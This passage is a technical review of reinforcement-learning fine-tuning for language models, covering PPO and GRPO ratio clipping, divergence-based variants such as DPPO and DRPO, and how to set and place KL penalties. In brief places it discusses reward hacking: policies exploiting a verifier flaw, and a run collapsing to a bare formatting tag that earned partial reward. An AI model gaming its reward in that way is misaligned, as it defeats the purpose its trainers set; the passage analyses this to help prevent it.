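In the top left and bottom right cells, the token's probability has moved the wrong way, and the minimum in the objective preserves its gradient. Wang and colleagues also tried clipping without the minimum, which gives such tokens no gradient, and it performed extremely badly.

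In the bottom right cell, nothing caps the factor $\rho$ in the gradient, so a token with a negative advantage and a ratio of 10 has ten times the weight it had at a ratio of 1. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *CPGD*, suspect that this lets a few bad samples dominate an update and ruin a run. One remedy is dual clipping, which also removes the gradient in that cell once the ratio passes a second limit, which they set at 3. It kept GRPO stable in their tests but left some bad tokens with no gradient.

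### Trust regions and the origin of the clip

Clipping began as a cheap substitute for a stricter method. Advantages estimated from one policy's behavior are a good guide only for policies close to it, and researchers call the neighborhood in which they hold a trust region. TRPO (Trust Region Policy Optimization), an algorithm from 2015, enforces one explicitly:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}[\rho A]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mu\,\|\,\pi)\big]\le\delta$$

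Solving this problem requires information about the curvature of the KL divergence, which takes a lot of computation for a large network. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced the clip so that an ordinary optimizer could be used instead. The paper compared settings on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, against 0.76 at 0.1 and 0.70 at 0.3. With no clip and no penalty, the average was −0.39. The default of 0.2 dates from this paper, whose robotics policies had two hidden layers of 64 units each.

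Clipping does not always keep probability ratios within the clip range. Wang and colleagues found some ratios above 4 on almost all of their control tasks, although the upper limit was 1.2. In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) also found that PPO's largest ratios consistently exceeded the limit. But when the hyperparameters were well tuned, the average KL between successive policies stayed small, within the bound they used for TRPO. They concluded that step size depends mainly on how the optimizer is run and less on the clipped objective.

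### Why clipped tokens keep moving

Because all tokens share the same weights, the gradients of other tokens can push a clipped token's ratio further outside the clip range, even though the clip has removed that token's own gradient. Wang and colleagues prove that this happens, for a small enough step, whenever the gradient of the whole objective has a component that pushes the clipped ratio outward. This condition held for 25 to 45 percent of samples, depending on the task.

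Momentum adds to the effect. With Adam's usual settings, a weight whose steady gradient suddenly drops to zero still moves a total distance of about nine more full steps. Once a token's ratio is outside the interval, the clipped term has no gradient to bring it back. *Simple Policy Optimization* (2024) identifies this flaw as the main reason clipping fails to enforce a trust region.

Even if the sampled token's ratio stayed inside the interval, the distribution could still change a lot, because clipping applies only to tokens that the sampling policy picked. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the first one is sampled. An update could leave it at 0.5 while moving the others to 0.4999 and 0.0001. The sampled token's ratio is exactly 1, yet the KL divergence from the old distribution to the new one is 1.8 nats. Wang and colleagues show that this divergence has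 no upper limit, even when the sampled token's ratio stays inside the interval.

### One update per batch

Every ratio is 1 at the first update on a fresh batch, so the gradient is the same as without clipping. If training uses each batch for only one update, clipping has no effect, whatever the value of $\varepsilon$.

Making a single pass over the data is common. Dwyer, Sobey and Chapman (2026), in *It's Not You, It's Clipping*, note that some GRPO implementations, including Hugging Face's, default to it, which turns GRPO back into a plain policy gradient method. But a single pass can include several updates. If the program splits a batch of 256 into mini-batches of 32, it makes eight updates, and from the second onward the ratios can differ from 1.

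The clipped share in the training log indicates which case applies. If it is exactly zero at every step, the clip usually has no effect, and only the learning rate and any KL penalty are limiting drift. A small nonzero share can still matter. In Liu and colleagues' runs, the clip affected only about 1 percent of ratios, yet variants of their method with and without it behaved very differently. If the share climbs, fewer updates per batch or a lower learning rate is a better response than a narrower interval, which would zero the gradients of more tokens without keeping their ratios inside the interval.

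### From 1 percent to 95 percent in 25 batches

Even a clip that worked perfectly could not limit total drift, because the interval moves with the sampling policy. Take a token with a probability of 1 percent whose ratio reaches 1.2, the edge of the interval, in every batch. After 25 batches its probability is

$$0.01\times1.2^{25}\approx0.95$$

The policy used to choose this token once in a hundred times and now chooses it almost every time, even though no ratio ever left the interval. Halving $\varepsilon$ to 0.1 only extends the change to 48 batches. Spread over 272 batches, the same change needs an average ratio of 1.017, which is within any practical clip range.

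So a narrower clip is the wrong fix for a policy that has drifted too far from its starting point. It may slow the drift, but the logged ratios can stay in their normal range throughout the run even as the policy keeps drifting.

### Large ratios, small shifts

The ratio is also a poor measure of how much an update has changed the policy. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give two examples in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*. If a token's probability rises from 0.00001 to 0.001, the ratio is 100, far outside any usual clip interval, but the probability has changed by only about 0.1 percentage points. If a token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, the ratio is 0.81, which is within the interval for a clip range of 0.2, even though the probability has changed by 19 percentage points.

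The natural measure of such shifts is total variation, half the sum of the absolute changes in probability over the vocabulary. It is related to the ratio by

$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}(\mu,\pi)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[|\rho-1|\big]$$

where the average is over tokens drawn from the sampling policy. Clipping in effect tests $|\rho-1|$ for the one token drawn. With a handful of possible actions, a single draw may be informative enough. A language model has a vocabulary of around 100,000 tokens, most of them very improbable at any given position, and the ratios of improbable tokens are extremely noisy.

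Improbable tokens are common in aggregate. In *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that tokens with a probability of 1 percent or less made up 7.8 percent of the text sampled from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, an Alibaba model with 30 billion parameters. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *BandPO* that with a clip of 0.2, a token at 8 percent can rise by only 1.6 percentage points before its gradient disappears. Above 83 percent, the upper limit has no effect, since 1.2 times the probability would exceed 1.

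Qi and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with GRPO and switched off the clip for tokens with a probability below 10 percent, which made training considerably faster. Most of the tokens that the standard clip had excluded from the update had probabilities below 15 percent, and many occurred where the model spread its probability over several possible next tokens. Removing both the lower and upper limits for rare tokens worked best. Removing only the lower limit sped up early training, but diversity then collapsed. Removing only the upper limit, an extreme form of a common adjustment meant to preserve diversity, brought little gain in speed.

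BandPO keeps the clip but computes its limits from a KL budget, so they depend on the token's probability. With a budget of 0.1 nats, a token's probability can rise from 8 percent to about 25 percent, or fall from 99 percent to about 87 percent, before the token loses its gradient. Li and colleagues report consistent gains over standard GRPO on mathematics with three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters.

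### A KL term toward the sampling policy

Another way to limit per-update drift is to subtract a KL penalty measured from the sampling policy:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\rho A-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mu\,\|\,\pi)\big]$$

A KL penalty toward the sampling policy has a reference that changes with every batch, unlike the penalty in the GRPO objective, so it cannot limit total drift. Clipping has the same limitation. The penalty needs no extra model in memory, because the program already has the sampling policy's log-probabilities. Unlike clipping, it pulls the policy back, and the pull grows with the distance. The KL's gradient is zero when the two policies are identical, so with one update per fresh batch the penalty, like clipping, has no effect on average.

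$\beta$ is hard to choose because a good value for one task, or one stage of training, may be wrong for another. Schulman and colleagues therefore also tried an adaptive version, which doubles $\beta$ when the measured KL exceeds 1.5 times a target and halves it when the KL falls below the target divided by 1.5. On the robotics tasks, the best adaptive version scored 0.74 and the best fixed coefficient scored 0.72, both worse than clipping, which scored 0.82.

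Results look better when a KL term is added to the clip than when it replaces the clip. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model on multimodal problems at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, with no penalty toward a reference model. Plain GRPO became unstable and collapsed partway through. GRPO with an added KL term toward the sampling policy kept its ratios in a reasonable range and did not collapse. They also tried this kind of KL term without any clip, in a version of their own method that leaves the ratio out of the objective. Training looked stable, but responses shrank until the model produced little more than a formatting tag, which earned part of the reward.

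*Target Policy Optimization* (Kaddour, 2026) reports a starker comparison. The models were tiny two-layer transformers, trained from scratch to output a transformed copy of a short sequence and rewarded only if the whole sequence was right. Because there was no pretrained model to use as a reference, GRPO's KL term, with a coefficient of 0.04, measured divergence from the sampling policy. Training made several passes over each batch. The table gives the share of sequences with at least one mistake after training.

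| Sequence length | GRPO with the KL term | GRPO without it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 14.5% | 66.6% |
| 8 | 27.6% | 92.5% |
| 9 | 30.0% | Over 95% |
| 10 | 50.4% | Over 95% |

Without the KL term, the error rose during training even though the clip was still in place. The setting differs greatly from ordinary post-training because the learning rate was $10^{-3}$, about a thousand times the usual value for a language model, and the network was randomly initialized, so it started with no useful behavior. Still, the experiment shows that clipping alone can fail badly when training reuses data and rewards are rare.

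In a follow-up test, Kaddour removed the loss for all groups whose responses received equal rewards, which Ai2's trainer also drops, and GRPO's final error rose from 6.3 to 29.7 percent. When the objective includes a KL term toward the sampling policy, these groups pull the policy back toward it once other groups have moved the shared weights. Dropping them is harmless only if the objective has no such term.

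Reusing each batch more did not always increase the error in these experiments. GRPO's final error was 4.3 percent with one pass per batch, 37.6 percent with two, 6.3 percent with four and 1.1 percent with sixteen. The error follows no obvious pattern, so the number of passes is worth testing for each setup.

### DPPO: a limit on the probability shift

Qi and colleagues' own proposal, DPPO (Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization), keeps the structure of clipping but replaces the ratio test with a test of divergence. It multiplies each token's $\rho A$ by a mask:

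$$M=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } D>\delta \text{ and } A(\rho-1)>0\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The condition $A(\rho-1)>0$ means that the token's probability has already moved in the direction its advantage favors. $D$ is the divergence between the sampling policy and the current policy at that position. Computing it over the whole vocabulary takes too much memory, so the simplest version uses only the sampled token's probabilities, with $D=|\pi-\mu|$. This is the same as clipping the ratio to $1\pm\delta/\mu$, which is a wide interval for rare tokens and a narrow one for common tokens. With $\delta=0.15$, the token at 0.00001 can rise to about 0.15 before it loses its gradient, while the token at 0.99 loses its gradient once it falls to 0.84.

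To test stability, Qi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 1,460 math problems that it could already solve at least some of the time. A sound algorithm should approach 100 percent accuracy on these problems. Two methods with no trust region collapsed even at learning rates near $10^{-6}$, while DPPO came close to 100 percent.

They then looked for the smallest change that would keep the unrestricted method from collapsing. Ignoring tokens with a negative advantage whose probability had dropped by more than 0.5 was enough, and these accounted for at most 0.5 percent of updates. A threshold of 0.8 did not prevent the collapse. Their explanation is that heavily penalizing a token to which the model assigns a high probability can damage what it learned earlier.

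This is good evidence for limiting large drops, but not against ratio clipping. Any token that loses 50 percentage points of probability has a ratio of 0.5 or less, so a clip of 0.2 would have removed its gradient too. The evidence for DPPO over the ordinary clip comes from larger runs on about 13,000 mathematics problems, in five configurations based on models with 8 and 30 billion parameters. DPPO learned faster than GRPO, scored higher on AIME competition problems, and remained stable in runs where GRPO or another common method collapsed.

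DPPO's mask doesn't pull the policy back toward the sampling policy, and it recenters at every batch just as the clip does. For a rare token, it limits total drift less than the clip does. At 15 percentage points per batch, the token that needed 25 batches under the clip to go from 1 to 95 percent could get there in seven.

### DRPO: a penalty in place of the mask

Yao and colleagues replace DPPO's mask with a smooth penalty and call the result DRPO (Divergence Regularized Policy Optimization). The objective for one token is

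$$\rho A-\frac{|A|}{2\delta}\,\mu(\rho-1)^2$$

Differentiating gives the ordinary gradient $\rho A\,\nabla\log\pi$ multiplied by the weight

$$w=1-\mathrm{sign}\big(A(\rho-1)\big)\,\frac{|\pi-\mu|}{\delta}$$

As a token moves in the favored direction, its weight falls steadily from 1, reaches zero when the shift equals $\delta$, and then turns negative, which pushes the token back. This penalty comes from *Simple Policy Optimization*, which omits the factor $\mu$ and therefore measures movement by the ratio. The table shows all four rules applied to the earlier examples, assuming the advantage favors the move. The two ratio-based rules use $\varepsilon=0.2$, and the other two use $\delta=0.15$.

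| Gradient weight under | 0.00001 to 0.001 | 0.99 to 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio clipping | 0 | 1 |
| *Simple Policy Optimization* | −494 | 0.04 |
| DPPO | 1 | 0 |
| DRPO | 0.99 | −0.27 |

The two ratio-based rules restrict the harmless change but allow the large one. The ratio-based penalty is the more dangerous of the two because one rare token can produce an enormous corrective gradient.

Yao and colleagues tested DRPO in six settings, all at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, with models of 1.5 to 35 billion parameters. Two of the settings used FP8, an 8-bit number format that saves memory but adds rounding error. DRPO trained stably in all six and matched or beat the accuracy of the best competing method on AIME problems. GRPO and *Simple Policy Optimization* were often unstable, and they tended to collapse early in the FP8 settings. An objective with no trust region did well in some settings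 but deteriorated in three, and in one of these a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 25 to 17 percent. A KL penalty toward the sampling policy, used without a clip, did worse than DRPO in all six settings, because its gradient depends on the ratio and so it misses the same policy changes that the ratio misses.

The reported threshold for DRPO, $\delta=12.5$, is hard to reconcile with the theory because a probability cannot shift by more than 1. Taken literally, this threshold keeps the weight between 0.92 and 1.08, never negative, so the objective is almost the same as one with no trust region. Yet Yao and colleagues attribute most of the gain to the corrective push outside the boundary. The code may scale the threshold differently from the formula, so it is worth checking the released code before copying the value. DPPO's threshold is easier to interpret, but it also needed tuning.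 A value of 0.15 worked best for the 30-billion-parameter model at ordinary precision, and 0.6 worked best when both generation and training used FP8. At 0.6, DPPO performed about as well as DRPO.

A smooth rule does not necessarily limit drift. Dwyer and colleagues replace the ratio with $(1-\alpha)\rho+\alpha$ and call this a soft trust region. But its gradient is $1-\alpha$ times the unclipped gradient for every token, however far the token has moved, and an optimizer like Adam cancels that constant factor. Their method beat clipping on small mathematics models, but this may be more because clipping hurt those runs than because smoothing helped.

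### GSPO: one ratio for the whole response

GSPO (Group Sequence Policy Optimization), which a team at Alibaba introduced in 2025, changes the unit of clipping. A verifier scores a whole response, and Kaddour describes GSPO as a fix for the mismatch between such rewards and token-level ratios. It computes one ratio per response, the geometric mean of the token ratios:

$$s=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(o\mid q)}{\mu(o\mid q)}\right)^{1/|o|}$$

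where $o$ is the response, $q$ the prompt and $|o|$ the length in tokens. The clip then keeps or drops all the tokens of a response together.

Averaging dampens the noise from rare tokens. If one token in a 1,000-token response has a ratio of 100 and the rest have a ratio of 1, then $s$ is 1.0046. Averaging dampens real shifts just as much. If one token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80 and the rest stay the same, $s$ is 0.9998. An interval of 0.8 to 1.2 would be far too wide here, because a 1,000-token response would have to become about $10^{79}$ times more probable to reach $s=1.2$. GSPO therefore needs a much smaller $\varepsilon$ than token-level clipping.

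### Stale data and numerical mismatch

So far the sampling policy has been an exact earlier copy of the policy. In large systems, two things spoil that picture.

The first is stale data. To keep hardware busy, many systems generate responses and train at the same time, so a response may come from weights that are several updates old by the time the trainer uses it. Kaddour cites ScaleRL, a 2025 study of large training runs, as finding that the degree of staleness changes how efficiently a run uses computation but not the performance it eventually reaches. That is reassuring for moderate delays if the run remains stable, but training was not always stable for Miahi and Belilovsky's Llama model.

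The second is the rounding mismatch between the program that generates text and the program that computes gradients, which affects ratios most for rare tokens. If the first program computes a token's probability as 0.00001 and the second computes it as 0.00003, the difference is negligible, but the ratio is 3 before any learning has happened. A ratio clip will then discard that token's gradient if its advantage is positive.

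The clip's effect depends on which program supplies the denominator of the ratio. Many open-source trainers recompute the sampled tokens' probabilities with the training software. Every ratio then starts at 1, even if the training and generating programs assign different probabilities, so the clip does not respond to that mismatch. Qi and colleagues recommend using the probabilities that the generating program recorded when it wrote the text. When they switched a stable DPPO run to recomputed probabilities, the mismatch grew and performance collapsed. Skipping the recomputation also reduces the computation needed for training by about a quarter.

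Another option is to discard the affected tokens. Kaddour describes a method called IcePop, which drops a token's gradient when the two programs' probabilities differ by too large a factor. Capping the ratio instead keeps the gradient, but in Qi and colleagues' tests, runs with capped ratios collapsed sooner than runs without the cap. They suspect that capping systematically weakens the signal from rare tokens.

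Long agent runs, in which a model works through many rounds of tool use before it gets a reward, make both problems worse. Staleness increases because the episodes take so long and vary so much in length. The trainer can wait for the slowest episodes or keep updating without them, in which case the longest episodes provide the most outdated data. If the system loads new weights partway through an episode, a single response contains text from several versions of the policy.

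Mismatch accumulates with response length. If rounding disturbs each token's log-probability by a random 0.01, the errors typically add up to about 0.3 over 1,000 tokens, which changes the probability of the whole response by a factor of about 1.4. Over 100,000 tokens, they add up to about 3.2, a factor of about 24. Errors that were consistently in one direction would add up faster.

Qi and colleagues' theory points the same way. They prove that the true improvement in expected reward is at least the improvement that the token-level objective predicts, minus

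$$2\,\xi\,T(T-1)\,D_{\max}^2$$

where $\xi$ is the largest possible reward, $T$ the maximum length in tokens and $D_{\max}$ the largest total variation at any position. For a reward of at most 1 and a length of 1,000 tokens, keeping this term below 0.1 would require that no position shift by more than about 0.02 percentage points. At 10,000 tokens, the limit is ten times smaller. No practical clip or mask comes near such values, so the theorem guarantees nothing about a real run, but it does explain why a threshold that works on short answers may be too loose for long ones. A developer who moves from short answers to agent tasks should store, for every token, the generating program's probability and the version of the weights that produced it. Comparing these with the trainer's probabilities before the first update on a batch separates the two problems: the gap on tokens from the current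 weights is numerical mismatch, and any additional gap on older tokens comes from staleness.

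## Setting a KL penalty: strength, placement and reference model

Unlike clipping, a KL penalty with a fixed reference model can limit total drift. The strength of this limit depends on the coefficient $\beta$, which is the reward subtracted per nat of divergence, and on how much reward the policy can gain by diverging.

### The best policy under the penalty

For one prompt $x$, with the penalty applied to whole responses $y$, the objective is

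$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

To find the policy that maximizes it, define a new distribution

$$\pi_\star(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms gives $r=\beta\log(\pi_\star/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\beta\log Z$. When this replaces $r$ in the objective, the reference model's terms cancel:

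$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\star)$$

The first term is the same for every policy, and the KL divergence is zero only when $\pi=\pi_\star$, so $\pi_\star$ is the best policy. Lambert calls it the "reward-tilted reference". It multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and renormalizes.

Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and the reference model is right 10 percent of the time. The best policy under a KL penalty with coefficient $\beta$ then succeeds with probability $0.1e^{1/\beta}/(0.1e^{1/\beta}+0.9)$.

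| $\beta$ | Success rate | KL from the reference, per response | Cost in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 0.07 nats | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 45% | 0.41 nats | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 94% | 1.96 nats | 0.39 |
| 0.1 | 99.96% | 2.30 nats | 0.23 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 2.30 nats | 0.0023 |

The KL levels off because a policy can always succeed with only a small KL. A policy that gives only the reference model's correct responses, in their original proportions, makes each of them ten times as probable, so its KL is $\ln 10$, or 2.3 nats for the whole response, regardless of its length. At a coefficient of 0.001, the policy gains 0.9 of reward and incurs a penalty of 0.0023.

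A small coefficient gives just as little protection against a loophole in the reward. Suppose one reference response in a million exploits a flaw in the verifier, and correct answers are 100,000 times more common. Exploits overtake correct answers once their reward is higher by more than $\beta\ln(10^5)$, or $11.5\beta$. With $\beta=0.1$, the exploit's reward would have to be 1.15 higher, a margin larger than the whole reward for a correct answer. With $\beta=0.001$, a margin of 0.012 is enough. If the two rewards are equal, the formula leaves the ratio of exploits to correct answers unchanged at any $\beta$, which also matters for diversity.

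A small coefficient can still restrain large departures from the reference model that don't increase reward. If a policy degenerates into text with a KL of 5 nats per token, a 1,000-token response has a KL of 5,000 nats. Even at $\beta=0.001$ the penalty is 5, which is more than a 0/1 reward can offset. Consistent with this, *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that training collapsed easily without a penalty and that a coefficient of 0.0001 prevented the collapse.

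The formula describes where training would end if it converged. Most runs stop earlier, so a run with a tiny KL coefficient may stay near its reference model mainly because of its learning rate and length rather than the penalty.

### Placing the penalty in the reward or in the loss

Developers originally put the KL penalty in the reward. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) traces this practice to KL control, a branch of control theory that predates language models, and dates the penalty's move into the loss to 2024, the year GRPO was introduced.

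When the KL penalty is part of the reward, as in PPO, the program subtracts the log ratio at each token but does not differentiate through it. The algorithm then turns the rewards into advantages, so each token's advantage reflects the penalties that come after it.

When the penalty is in the loss, the program differentiates a KL estimate with respect to the weights, so each token is penalized only for its own divergence. For example, the policy and the reference model might assign the same probability to an opening word that leads into a passage where the policy has drifted by 5 nats. With the penalty in the reward, that word is penalized by $5\beta$, but with the penalty in the loss it isn't penalized, even though avoiding it would avoid the drift.

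*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao et al.) proves that a penalty on each token alone omits this part of the gradient even when every response is fresh. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) finds the same omission in open-source projects and papers, and describes the result as a partial gradient at best.

Moving the penalty into the reward is not a safe fix for GRPO, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. Suppose all four responses to a prompt are correct, and their summed log ratios are 1, 2, 3 and 4 nats. The verifier gives each response a reward of 1, so ordinary GRPO would give each an advantage of zero. With $\beta=0.001$ in the reward, the four totals become 0.999, 0.998, 0.997 and 0.996. Standardizing them gives advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, and any other positive $\beta$ would give the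 same four numbers. Even a negligible penalty therefore produces full-size advantages when the verifier's rewards are equal. When Yao and colleagues subtracted each response's KL from its reward before standardizing, training collapsed on all three models they tried, with 1.7, 4 and 30 billion parameters.

Their alternative computes the GRPO advantage from the verifier's reward alone and then subtracts the KL cost from each token onward:

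$$\hat A_{i,t}=A_i-\beta\sum_{j\ge t}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,j}\mid q,o_{i,<j})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(o_{i,j}\mid q,o_{i,<j})}$$

This correction takes about ten lines of code and no extra model passes. On the 30-billion-parameter model, it beat the ordinary loss penalty on all six mathematics benchmarks, scoring 64 percent against 51 percent on AIME24, counting a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts was correct. On the 4-billion-parameter model, the loss penalty did better on four of the six. Omitting these terms does make the gradient wrong, but correcting it does not reliably produce a better model.

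### The gradient of each estimator

A KL estimate can have the right average value and still push the policy in the wrong direction. The average is over samples from the policy, so changing the weights changes both the estimate for each sample and how often each sample appears. Differentiating the estimate captures only the first of these changes.

Write $\delta=\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ for the log ratio of one sampled token. Because probabilities always sum to 1,

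$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\nabla\log\pi]=\sum_a\pi(a)\frac{\nabla\pi(a)}{\pi(a)}=\nabla\sum_a\pi(a)=0$$

The true gradient of the reverse KL at one position is therefore

$$\nabla\sum_a\pi(a)\,\delta(a)=\sum_a\delta(a)\nabla\pi(a)+\sum_a\nabla\pi(a)=\mathbb{E}_\pi[\delta\,\nabla\log\pi]$$

Schulman's k1 estimator is the log-ratio $\delta = \log\pi - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Because the reference model is frozen, the gradient of k1 is $\nabla\log\pi$, which averages to zero over samples from the policy. Using k1 as a loss therefore adds noise to the update without restraining drift from the reference.

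The gradient of k2, which is $\tfrac12\delta^2$, is $\delta\,\nabla\log\pi$. On average, this is exactly the reverse-KL gradient, although k2 is a biased estimate of the KL's value.

GRPO uses k3, whose gradient is $(1-\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi)\nabla\log\pi$. The 1 averages out, which leaves

$$-\sum_a\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)\,\nabla\log\pi(a)=\nabla D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$$

This is the gradient of the forward KL, as *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) also derives. So a program that uses k3 as its loss logs the reverse KL while reducing the forward KL.

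The distinction matters little while the policy is close to the reference model. The earlier two-token example has policy probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 and reference probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75. In that example, the average derivative with respect to the first token's logit (the raw score behind its probability) is 0 for k1, 0.275 for k2 and 0.250 for k3.

The estimators differ once the policy has almost stopped producing some kind of output. An example is the earlier policy that uses style B 1 percent of the time where its reference model uses it half of the time, with each style treated as a single token.

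| | k2 as loss | k3 as loss |
|---|---|---|
| Factor on $\nabla\log\pi$ when style A appears | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| Factor on $\nabla\log\pi$ when style B appears | −3.9 | −49 |
| Average pull on the logit of style B | 0.046 | 0.49 |

On average, k3 pulls style B back about eleven times as hard as k2, but 99 percent of that pull comes from the 1 percent of samples that contain B. k3 therefore pulls less than k2 in batches without B and can produce a very large update in batches that include it.

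Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe the same asymmetry in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*. For tokens the policy has come to favor, the factor in k3 never exceeds 1, while the log ratio keeps growing. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model on fresh data with each estimator in the loss. The run with k1 was almost the same as one with no penalty. With k2, the policy stayed closer to the reference model than with k3, and rewards and response lengths varied less. They used a coefficient of 0.5, far above the usual values for such tasks, so the gap may be smaller in ordinary runs.

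They also prove that k2 in the loss is equivalent to k1 in the reward, but their proof treats a whole response as a single action. Most implementations apply k2 token by token, so the gradient again ignores how each token affects the KL penalty on later tokens.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide for practitioners, advises putting k1 in the reward because studies found that, on tasks outside the training domain, this clearly beat putting k3 in the loss. That advice suits PPO, but for GRPO, the results of Yao and colleagues favor subtracting the log ratios after computing the advantages. A simpler option is to keep the penalty in the loss and switch to k2, or to the variant in the training library verl that logs k3 but uses the gradient of k2.

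### The missing weight on older data

The derivations above assume the tokens came from the current policy, which is true only for the first update on a batch. For later updates, PPO and GRPO correct the reward term by multiplying it by the probability ratio $\rho$, but GRPO's KL term has no such factor. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding it, making the penalty on each token $\rho\,k_3$.

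The added factor also repairs the gradient on fresh data, provided the program differentiates through $\rho$. At the first update $\rho$ equals 1, but its gradient is $\nabla\log\pi$. The gradient of the product is then

$$\Big(k_3+1-\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi}\Big)\nabla\log\pi=\delta\,\nabla\log\pi$$

because $k_3=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi-1+\delta$. This matches the gradient of k2 on every sample. If the program treats $\rho$ as a constant, the correction adjusts for the age of the data but leaves the forward-KL gradient in place.

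Zhang and colleagues report scores up to 6 points higher than a strong baseline on AIME 2024 and 2025. Their method also changes the clipping rule and periodically updates the reference model, so the gain does not measure the effect of the missing weight alone.

A large $\rho$ makes the corrected penalty noisy, so Liu and colleagues recommend clipping the KL term as well as weighting it. A penalty inside the reward or the advantage needs no separate correction, because the algorithm already multiplies the advantage by $\rho$ and clips it. For older data, Zang recommends computing the KL over the entire vocabulary at each position. This takes more computation but removes the sampling error in the choice of token, though the preceding text still comes from the older policy.

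### Choosing the strength

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues fine-tuned language models on human preferences and let a controller choose the coefficient. They picked a target KL from the reference model, and the controller adjusted $\beta$ to reach it. Lambert gives the rule as

$$e_t=\mathrm{clip}\Big(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t-\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\Big),\qquad \beta_{t+1}=\beta_t(1+0.1\,e_t)$$

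The controller raises $\beta$ when the KL is above the target, which pulls the policy back, and lowers $\beta$ when the KL is below it. Each update changes $\beta$ by at most 2 percent, so doubling it takes at least 35 updates. Unlike the adaptive penalty in the original PPO paper, the controller tracks the KL from the reference model, so it can hold total drift to a target.

The controller makes experiments easier to compare, because runs with different random seeds end up at about the same KL. It works less well when responses get longer, because a fixed target per response then allows less divergence per token. The target also gives no information about whether the last nat of KL added any useful reward.

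Most developers now use a small fixed coefficient or none. Hugging Face has removed the controller from its library, and Lambert lists a fixed coefficient of 0.05, applied in the loss, for Ai2's trainer.

Published KL coefficients fall into two rough ranges, higher with learned reward models and lower with verifiers. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) used learned reward models in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They searched between 0.03 and 0.15 for most of their models, and used 0.06 for summarization with a 1B-parameter model and 0.1 for instruction following with a 1.5B-parameter model. Recent work with verifiers often uses 0.001 or 0.0001, although *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04 with a reward model on mathematics.

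A KL coefficient $\beta$ is only safe to copy along with the reward scale it was tuned for. The best policy depends on $r/\beta$, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$. GRPO's standardization removes any overall reward scale but introduces a different one for each prompt. For 0/1 rewards, it multiplies the reward's part of the gradient by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the success rate, and does not change the penalty. This factor is 2 for a prompt the model solves half the time and about 10 for one it solves 1 percent of the time. The same $\beta$ is therefore about five times weaker, relative to the reward, on the harder prompt.

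A practical way to choose $\beta$ is to start from a value that worked in a similar setup, try others a factor of 2 or 3 apart, and record the KL per response and the score on held-out tasks for each. If two values give the same held-out score, the larger is preferable because it gives that score with less drift. If changing $\beta$ tenfold leaves the KL unchanged, something else, such as the learning rate, is limiting the drift.

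The coefficient can also fall during training, which lets the policy move further from the reference model as it improves. Ackermann and colleagues divided theirs by 2 in the second stage, by 3 in the third and so on. This schedule beat a fixed coefficient but did worse than resetting the reference model.

### Reference resets and the ProRL runs

A reference reset replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the policy. The best-documented use of resets is ProRL (Prolonged Reinforcement Learning), an NVIDIA project that tested whether a small model keeps improving over thousands of training steps.

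The recipe in *Scaling Up RL* started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that supervised fine-tuning had already taught to reason at length. The training set had about 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, all with rewards from verifiers. The KL coefficient was 0.0001 and the learning rate was $2\times10^{-6}$.

Other groups had argued for dropping the penalty because a model naturally moves far from its starting point as it learns to reason. The team thought this applied mainly to base models without supervised fine-tuning. Their starting model already wrote coherent reasoning, so staying near it had some value, and they found that a small penalty kept training stable and outputs diverse.

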